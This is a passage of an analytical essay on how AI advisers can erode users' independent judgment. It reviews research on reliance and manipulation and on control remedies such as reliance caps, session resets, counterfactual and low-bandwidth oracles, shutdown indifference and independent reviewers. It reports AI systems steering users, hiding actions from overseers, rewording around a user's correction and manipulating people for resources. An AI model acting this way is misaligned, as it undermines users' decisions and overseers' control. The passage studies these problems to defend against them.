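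Agency may also be a matter of degree. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests we might be more inclined to attribute agency to systems that adapt robustly across many environments to achieve coherent goals. On this view, an adviser that could adapt only its compliments would be less of an agent than one that could also find new ways to keep the saver from asking anyone else.

### The effects of an agent and the aims of an agent

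People who call an advice-giving system an agent may mean that it has the effects of one, because a person carries out what it recommends, or that it has aims. Either can be true without the other. A map that shows a bridge in the wrong place can send many drivers to the wrong part of the river, though it has no aims. An adviser that is trying to sell annuities to a saver who ignores its advice has an aim but no effect on her.

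Oberman's measure of a system's power depends only on the system's effects. It is the furthest that the system's messages could move events from the course they would have taken if the person had acted as usual. The measure is zero if the messages change nothing, and it equals the power of an agent acting directly if she always complies, which is a reliance of 1. Kenton and colleagues remark that people can be almost perfectly agentic in some contexts and "manipulable like tools in others", which describes the saver at a reliance of 1.

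#### The argument that only effects matter

The initiation check is supposed to stop bad advice from becoming bad actions. If the saver no longer judges the advice, her pension suffers equally whether the adviser was pursuing a sale or repeating an error from its training text. Intent therefore matters more for blaming a manipulator than for deciding whether the requester's judgment still works. Researchers can also measure effects, as they did with the analysts, without first determining a model's goals.

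Another of Kenton and colleagues' examples supports this view. In a common design for learning systems, a component called the critic estimates how much reward each action would bring, and another called the actor uses those estimates to choose actions. The critic aims only to make accurate estimates and the actor aims only to do what the critic rates highest, but together they steer their surroundings towards reward. Kenton and colleagues show that someone who overlooked the actor's agency could wrongly conclude that the system wasn't trying to influence anything.

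A saver who always followed her adviser would be in the actor's position. Even if the adviser only reported which option would score best on some measure, the two together would pursue a high score on that measure. Someone who looked inside the adviser for an aim to steer her would miss this.

#### The reply that aims predict the response to correction

When the publisher corrects the bridge on the map, drivers stop arriving at the riverbank, and nothing counteracts the correction. A system with an aim may respond to a correction by finding another way to the same result. For example, when Williams and colleagues filtered their training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and began to talk users out of making them.

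Kenton and colleagues also analyse a learner whose decisions a human can override. The learner will generally do worse if it ignores what it knows about how the overrides work, so the best policy takes them into account. It might do this without resisting them, by choosing actions that the human has no wish to override, which may be just what she wants, or actions that she is less likely to notice.

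Suppose the saver decides to reject any reply that recommends an annuity. An adviser that recommends annuities because of a factual error will keep doing so, and she will keep rejecting its advice. An adviser that is trying to sell them has a reason to drop the word and talk about "income you can't outlive" instead. Before she adopted her rule, the two might have sent identical messages with identical effects, so she couldn't tell from a record of those effects whether the rule would work.

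This reply seems right, but it requires only adaptation, not aims in any richer sense. The saver needs to know what, if anything, will adjust when she pushes back, not whether the adviser really wants something. If the training process will adjust, a corrected model may revert the next time the company trains it on the same kind of ratings. If the operator will adjust, fixing the model will achieve little, because the operator can write a new instruction. An aim inferred from old conversations is a less reliable guide, since several aims may fit those conversations but imply different responses to an untried correction.

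So effects are enough to show that the check has weakened, while repairing it also requires finding out what adapts.

### Calling a product a tool

The word "agent" has several meanings in computing, and the meaning of "tool" changes with them. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) notes that technical papers often call AI systems agents whether or not they meet any deeper criteria. It cites a 1995 paper by Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, whose "weak notion" of agency includes autonomy, interaction with other agents, timely responses to the environment and taking the initiative. A request-gated system doesn't take the initiative, so a company can fairly call it a tool in this sense. Adviser C doesn't take the initiative either, but it still teaches the saver to distrust her own judgment.

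In law, an agent is someone who agrees to act on another person's behalf and under that person's control. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that an agent must act only for that person's benefit, and that software differs from a human agent because it doesn't agree to anything. The adviser with a hidden instruction is therefore not the saver's agent in the legal sense, but this should hardly reassure her. A human agent of hers who promoted annuities to please someone else would be breaking a duty to her. Calling the adviser a tool correctly implies that it never agreed to act for her, but it can influence her as much as a human agent could.

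Margaryan cites the philosopher Thomas Fuchs, who argues that when people seem to hand agency to machines, they really hand it to the people who design and control the machines. This describes the hidden instruction well, because the operator chose the aim. It fits training on approval less well, because a company that wanted only satisfied customers may have ended up with an adviser that flatters them. The company is still responsible for the training, but its intentions would not show what the adviser had learned to do.

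Someone who buys a product called a "tool" can reasonably expect it to wait until she asks. But she can't tell from the label what the product's developers reward, whether they retrain it on her reactions, or whose instructions it follows when she asks.

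## What could keep the request independent of the system

Some remedies change the system, and others change what the people around it do. Changing the system may remove its incentive to steer the saver or limit how much it can influence her, but it doesn't make her a better judge of the answers. For her request to work as a check, someone still has to make a judgment that the system did not shape. A remedy helps to the extent that it supplies such a judgment or protects an existing one.

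### Capping reliance and resetting it

Oberman analyses two safeguards in his model of growing reliance. With a cap, someone outside the conversation keeps the user's reliance below a fixed level, regardless of the messages. With a reset, reliance returns to its starting point after a set number of rounds.

A cap needs someone to enforce it. For example, the saver's pension provider could send nine in ten of her decisions, picked at random, to a professional who had not seen the adviser's answers. The adviser could then determine at most a tenth of them, however much she trusted it. Oberman's bound on lost control would then hold permanently, with the cap $\bar\varepsilon$ replacing her current reliance. The value she can guarantee herself is never more than $\bar\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ below what she could secure alone from the same position. Since the most she could gain is $1/(1-\gamma)$,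 the bound is useful only if the cap is below $1-\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.95$, a cap of 1 per cent limits her loss to a fifth of the maximum, but a cap of 5 per cent gives no guarantee.

Because the cap applies "from the same position," if the adviser has already led her to buy an annuity she can't return, it protects only the choices she has left. Oberman can also bound her loss counted from the first day, but only because that calculation gives little weight to harm that comes late.

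A reset works on the system's motive. In Oberman's main example, the first cultivating message costs 0.1 of approval and earns back 0.01 in every later round. In a session of 15 rounds, a message sent in the first round has 14 rounds to repay its cost. At $\gamma = 0.95$ it earns

$$0.01\,(0.95 + 0.95^2 + \dots + 0.95^{14}) \approx 0.097,$$

which is slightly too little. A sixteenth round raises the total to 0.102, and cultivation pays. Oberman's general threshold for the length of a session is

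$$\tau^* = 1 + \frac{\ln \hat\varepsilon}{\ln \gamma} \approx 15.6,$$

where $\hat\varepsilon$, about 0.474 here, is the reliance at which cultivation would stop without resets. The highest-scoring policy therefore never cultivates in 15-round sessions but does in 16-round ones.

The threshold depends heavily on how quickly messages build reliance. If each message were ten times as effective, the same formula would give a threshold of about 2, so even a three-round session would be too long. The result also assumes that reliance returns to zero. Deleting the chat history clears the adviser's memory, but the saver may trust it just as much next month. If she does, cultivation could still be worthwhile across sessions, unless the company trained the system on each session separately.

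Neither safeguard can replace the other. If a cap allows even one message that cultivates reliance, the system still has an incentive to build as much reliance as the cap permits. A reset can remove that incentive, but it doesn't limit influence within a session. The analysts followed their agent about 72 per cent of the time in a single sitting, so a reset at the end would have come too late.

A reset also doesn't stop a system from promoting annuities for some other reason, such as an operator's instruction. Suppose every message in a 15-round session urges the saver to buy an annuity and builds her reliance at the rate in Oberman's example. Suppose too that she can buy in any round and would never have done so on her own. The chance that she has bought one by the end is about 65 per cent, even though her reliance started at zero.

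Both safeguards make the adviser less helpful. A cap limits good advice as much as bad, so the professional would decide nine cases in ten even if the adviser was usually right. With a reset, the saver would have to explain her health and income again every session, and the adviser couldn't notice if her circumstances have changed since last year. Neither safeguard restores skills she has lost through disuse.

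### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a "counterfactual oracle", meant to remove even an arbitrarily intelligent system's motive to influence its reader. Occasionally, a chance event permanently hides the answer from people, and an automated program waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it. Otherwise, the system receives a score of zero and shuts down, and people read its answer only after that.

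Let $I_E$ be 1 if the answer is hidden and 0 if it is not, and let $S(F,o)$ be a score that rewards an honest forecast $o$ of some quantity $F$. The system's reward is

$$R = I_E\,S(F,o),$$

and the best answer is $\mathbb{E}[F \mid E]$, the value to expect if nobody reads the forecast. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains the effect on incentives. What happens in the world where people do read the answer no longer affects the reward, so the system gains nothing by changing it. This would deal with the saver's two self-confirming forecasts of 30 and 95 per cent, because the oracle would predict what she would do if she heard neither.

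Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the counterfactual design on 26 fictional companies, using a small neural network to forecast their profits. If a forecast was published, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the forecast. For example, a company that would have made 6 without a forecast made 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero when nobody saw its forecasts, but not when people did. A forecaster rewarded for being right after publication would have done best by announcing 10.5 for that company, because its profit would then have been 10.5 (4.2 + 6.3). The counterfactual design avoids inflating the forecast in this way, but the forecast people read is of what would have happened if nobody had read it.

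Such an answer can still be useful. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people asking about future risks want warnings that turn out false because someone acted on them. An oracle scored on whether its published warnings came true would have a reason to avoid warnings that prevented the harm. The paper also describes a variant in which the hidden answers occur only in the system's planning model, so people don't have to discard real answers.

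The design is much less suitable for advice. The automated program must be able to score the answer and be hard to manipulate. An oracle can predict whether a medical treatment will work only if someone tries the treatment when the answer is hidden. The saver could ask what annuity rates will be in June, but "What should I do?" has no outcome to score an answer against. If an answer was hidden and she asked a second oracle the same question, the first might anticipate this and base its forecast on her reading the second one's answer.

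*Contest*, a post offering $1,000 for good questions to put to such oracles, accepts that users lose the chance to clarify terms through long discussions. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* is more doubtful that the design is safe. It argues that counterfactual oracles are safer only to the extent that they ignore the consequences of their answers, and that the versions people know how to build are less safe than some they don't know how to build.

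### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can give only answers from a list that people have checked in advance. The most restrictive version can answer only yes or no. They were mainly worried that an oracle would persuade people to release it, which is hard to do with a one-word answer. Restricting adviser C to a checked list would also stop it from flattering the saver or making pensions sound hopelessly complicated.

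The score has to depend only on the next answer, because a system scored on later answers too might send a harmful message in harmless pieces. Two oracles could also split a message this way. If people trust messages of at most five bits, they might try to choose among 1,024 options by asking one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. This is safe only if they can check and reward the first answer before asking for the second.

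People read these answers, so the system can still make its own forecasts come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it. Success can also be hard to judge afterwards. If the system picks a research project to fund, they suggest also funding a random project and rewarding the system for how much better its choice does.

Even a single number can steer someone whose reactions are predictable. In *Decision-aid or Controller?*, Xu and Dean (2023) describe a loan manager who underweights high probabilities. If an algorithm truthfully reports an 80 per cent chance of repayment, he treats it as 67 per cent, but he treats a reported 94 per cent as 80. They show that, under fairly general assumptions, an algorithm can learn such a pattern from past interactions even if it had to be truthful during them.

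A short answer also gives the saver less to judge. If the system answers only "annuity", she is protected from manipulation by a misleading argument but doesn't get the benefit of a good one. If she follows the answer, it is because she trusts the system. The design is therefore better suited to questions whose answers she can check for herself later than to a decision she makes once.

### A duty not to influence the decision to stop

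Carey and Everitt rule out inappropriate influence over the decision to disengage to keep the user vigilant, so that she asks for shutdown whenever she should. They also examine how a developer might achieve this.

One method, causal indifference, scores the chatbot as though someone else had set the user's decision. Let $R^N$ be its ordinary reward, such as minutes of conversation, and $R^S$ a reward for shutting down. The chatbot maximises

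$$\mathbb{E}[R^N \mid \mathrm{do}(H=1)] + \mathbb{E}[R^S \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)],$$

where $H=1$ means that she continues and $H=0$ that she asks it to stop. Nothing the chatbot says can change which case applies, so it earns nothing by talking her out of leaving. It might still do so by accident. Flattery may lengthen conversations with people who have decided to stay, and the same flattery may keep others from leaving. Carey and Everitt therefore need a separate assumption that an indifferent system leaves the user's judgment intact. They also note that the method gives the system no reason to inform her properly.

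They propose making her vigilance a direct constraint on whatever else the system maximises. But to apply the constraint exactly, the system would need to know what is good for her, and if it reliably knew that, her instructions would be much less useful. They suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan or training a system to describe the plan's consequences, and they expect that some existing methods will not provide the certainty their proof requires.

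The constraint covers only the decision to stop, so it would allow one of the paper's example systems, which cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power.

### Deciding before asking

The saver could write down her own choice and reasons before she opens the chat. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews evidence that people agree with an AI's decision more often when they see it before making their own. In the analysts' trial, the agent usually stated its position first.

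A note made in advance would not fully protect her from the agent's influence, since analysts who had already taken a side often changed it when the agent disagreed. The trial didn't randomly assign anyone to commit first, so it can't show how much committing first helps. But the note would let her see that she had changed her mind and check whether a new fact explains the change.

After she has used adviser C for ten months, the choice she writes down "before asking" may already reflect its earlier answers. A note from before the first conversation would be a better record of her own view, although her circumstances may have changed since.

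### A second person who can stop the decision

A second person helps most if she has facts that the adviser did not select and the power to stop the decision. If she reads only the transcript, she sees just the case the adviser chose to make, and without the power to stop the decision she can only add more advice. The saver's sister might help in this way if she had the original pension statements and the provider required her consent before any purchase that the saver couldn't undo. This would protect against the kind of loss that caps and resets still allow.

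People are also harder to control when they know things the system doesn't. Xu and Dean analyse when an algorithm can fully control a decision through its recommendations, but they assume that the person deciding knows nothing the algorithm doesn't. The sister may know that the saver's husband is ill and that the saver hasn't told the adviser.

Some evidence suggests that people also behave differently when they consult a person rather than an AI. *LLMs as Oracles* reports an experiment in which 520 people discussed a personal decision with either an AI or what they believed was another participant. People in the AI group asked it to make the judgment for them in 20.0 per cent of their messages, compared with 11.1 per cent in the other group. The supposed participant was also an AI, playing a human, and it may have replied in a different style, so people's beliefs about whom they were consulting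 may not explain the whole difference.

A second person can also block good advice. Xu and Dean cite a study in which clinicians chose antidepressants no more accurately with machine recommendations than without them, and both groups did worse than the machine alone. So it makes sense to let the second person stop a purchase only when a wrong refusal would do little harm and the purchase can't be undone. This is usually true of an annuity if the refusal delays it by a month.

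Asking reviewers to check everything may also make them worse at it. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who are constantly asked for permission stop paying close attention. They recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and preserving their professional skills. Their position paper draws on earlier research and doesn't test whether these measures work together.

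### Measuring how far people defer

Users are poor judges of their own reliance, so someone has to measure it. For *LLMs as Oracles*, 52 people shared their chat histories. Only 12 correctly named their most frequent way of using AI for personal questions, and the group underestimated how often they handed a judgment to the AI. After seeing a report on their own use, 19 said they intended to do this less, but the study didn't check whether they did.

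A provider could measure reliance more directly by copying the analysts' trial, with a coin flip deciding which of two defensible answers its adviser favours. Anyone enforcing a cap would need a measurement like this, and repeating it with the same users would show whether their reliance was growing.

By a rough calculation, estimating the average to within about 10 percentage points would take 400 decisions, half with each lean. At one decision a month, the saver would need more than thirty years to make that many, so a provider can use the method to detect deference among its users as a group, but she can't use it to learn how much she personally defers. It also requires deliberately steering people, which would be hard to justify without their consent or on questions where one answer is clearly worse. It brings in an outside judgment only if someone other than the provider sees the result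 and can act on it.

### Telling people about the influence

Smith and colleagues tried a prototype of their interface on 12 people before running the experiment in which disclosure greatly weakened a model's manipulation. A panel with a running list of tactics overwhelmed the participants, and they rarely used it, but they did notice short labels beneath individual messages. The labels helped one participant name a pressure she had already felt. People had less reason to look at the explanations when the manipulation was obvious.

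Everyone in the main experiment talked to a manipulative model, so the result doesn't show how warnings would affect trust in an honest one. Smith and colleagues worry that badly calibrated warnings could make people distrust AI in general. They cite research in which people who knew about a bias still gave the advice too much weight, or recognised manipulation but didn't change what they did. Labels can also go unnoticed, as they often did in Tang and Shin's advertising experiment.

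Knowing about the influence makes a decision maker harder to steer, but it also makes the advice he gets less precise. Xu and Dean model a decision maker who realises that the algorithm has different goals and adjusts for this. If he believed exact numbers, the algorithm would have a reason to distort them, so in equilibrium it can credibly give him only a range that contains the best decision. A warned loan manager might learn that the chance of repayment is between 70 and 90 per cent, but not that it is 80.

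It also matters who writes the warning. A notice that adviser B always recommends annuities gives the saver outside information if it comes from a regulator or an independent tester. If the same company writes both the advice and the warning, the saver depends on that company both for the advice and for judging it.

### Assistants that leave the judgment to the user

The saver could ask for considerations instead of a verdict, or a developer could make this the default. *LLMs as Oracles* tests both instructions and further training. Models told that the user wanted to work the question out for herself less often supplied the interpretation or decision. Training four openly available models on pairs of replies, with the less directive reply marked as better, had a similar effect. When the researchers let models guess what users wanted, the three commercial models assumed about half the time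 that users wanted a fast answer, while the open models rarely did.

Most of these results come from having another language model classify the replies, so they show that the wording changed but not that anyone decided more independently. When 200 people compared replies, they preferred the directive ones at first, but chose the others when asked which would help them develop their own interpretation. A company that trains its models on people's immediate preferences would therefore tend to remove the behaviour that this remedy adds.

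There is better evidence that an assistant's manner affects what people ask for. A three-week study randomly assigned 1,015 people an assistant that agreed with them, one that challenged them or a balanced one. People handed over a judgment in 5.4 per cent of their messages to the agreeable assistant, 5.5 per cent to the challenging one and 4.4 per cent to the balanced one, a difference of about one message in a hundred. The share rose over the three weeks with the agreeable assistant, while the smaller rise with the balanced one could have been chance. There is little other evidence that earlier answers change later requests.

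Even a balanced assistant chooses which considerations to mention. It lets the saver judge for herself, but it may not tell her how poor health affects an annuity if she never thinks to ask.

### Article 14 and its delay

The human-oversight duties for high-risk systems in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment in force since 27 July had postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. An ordinary chat adviser is probably not high-risk under the Act, so the saver may never benefit from Article 14.

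Where it does apply, the duty to be aware of automation bias relies on the person whose judgment the bias affects. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules list what overseers must be able to do but contain little about whether they realistically can at each decision. Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, generally forbidding anyone to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This is closer to the second person with the power to stop, although both people may be looking at the same match on the same screen.

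### Reviewers who use the same systems

The obvious objection to second reviewers is that they consult the same assistants. Oberman raises this objection to his own cap, since the people who run an institution are also users. Suppose again that ten of an adviser's hundred answers contain a serious mistake, and that the saver, who follows half of the answers without thinking, catches three of the mistakes. A reviewer who would catch six mistakes in ten by herself misses, on average, 2.8 of the remaining seven. If she also follows the adviser half the time, she misses about 4.9, and if she always follows it, she misses all seven. These figures assume that the saver's and reviewer's lapses are unrelated. If the same persuasive passage misleads both of them, the reviewer catches even fewer.

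Second reviewers can still help, but the number of signatures is not a good measure of independence. A reviewer who uses an assistant for other work can still judge the request from the original documents before consulting one. Switching to another company's assistant may help less than it seems to, because both products can favor the same conclusion.

Reviewers who can't avoid the system could use versions of it that favour opposite options. Suppose two reviewers would each choose either option half the time without help, and each follows an assistant as much as the analysts did. If both assistants favour the annuity, the reviewers will agree about 76 per cent of the time, mostly because they have heard the same case. If one assistant argues for the annuity and the other for staying invested, they will agree only about 24 per cent of the time, and whenever they agree, at least one of them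 has chosen against her assistant's advice. A disagreement gives a third person a reason to look at the pension itself.

People still have to set the opposite leans, choose the two options and decide which cases need a review. If those people all take their idea of a good pension from the same assistant, the procedure will miss whatever the assistant taught them to overlook. Oberman leaves open whether any limit could stay outside the system's influence once a whole society relies on that system.
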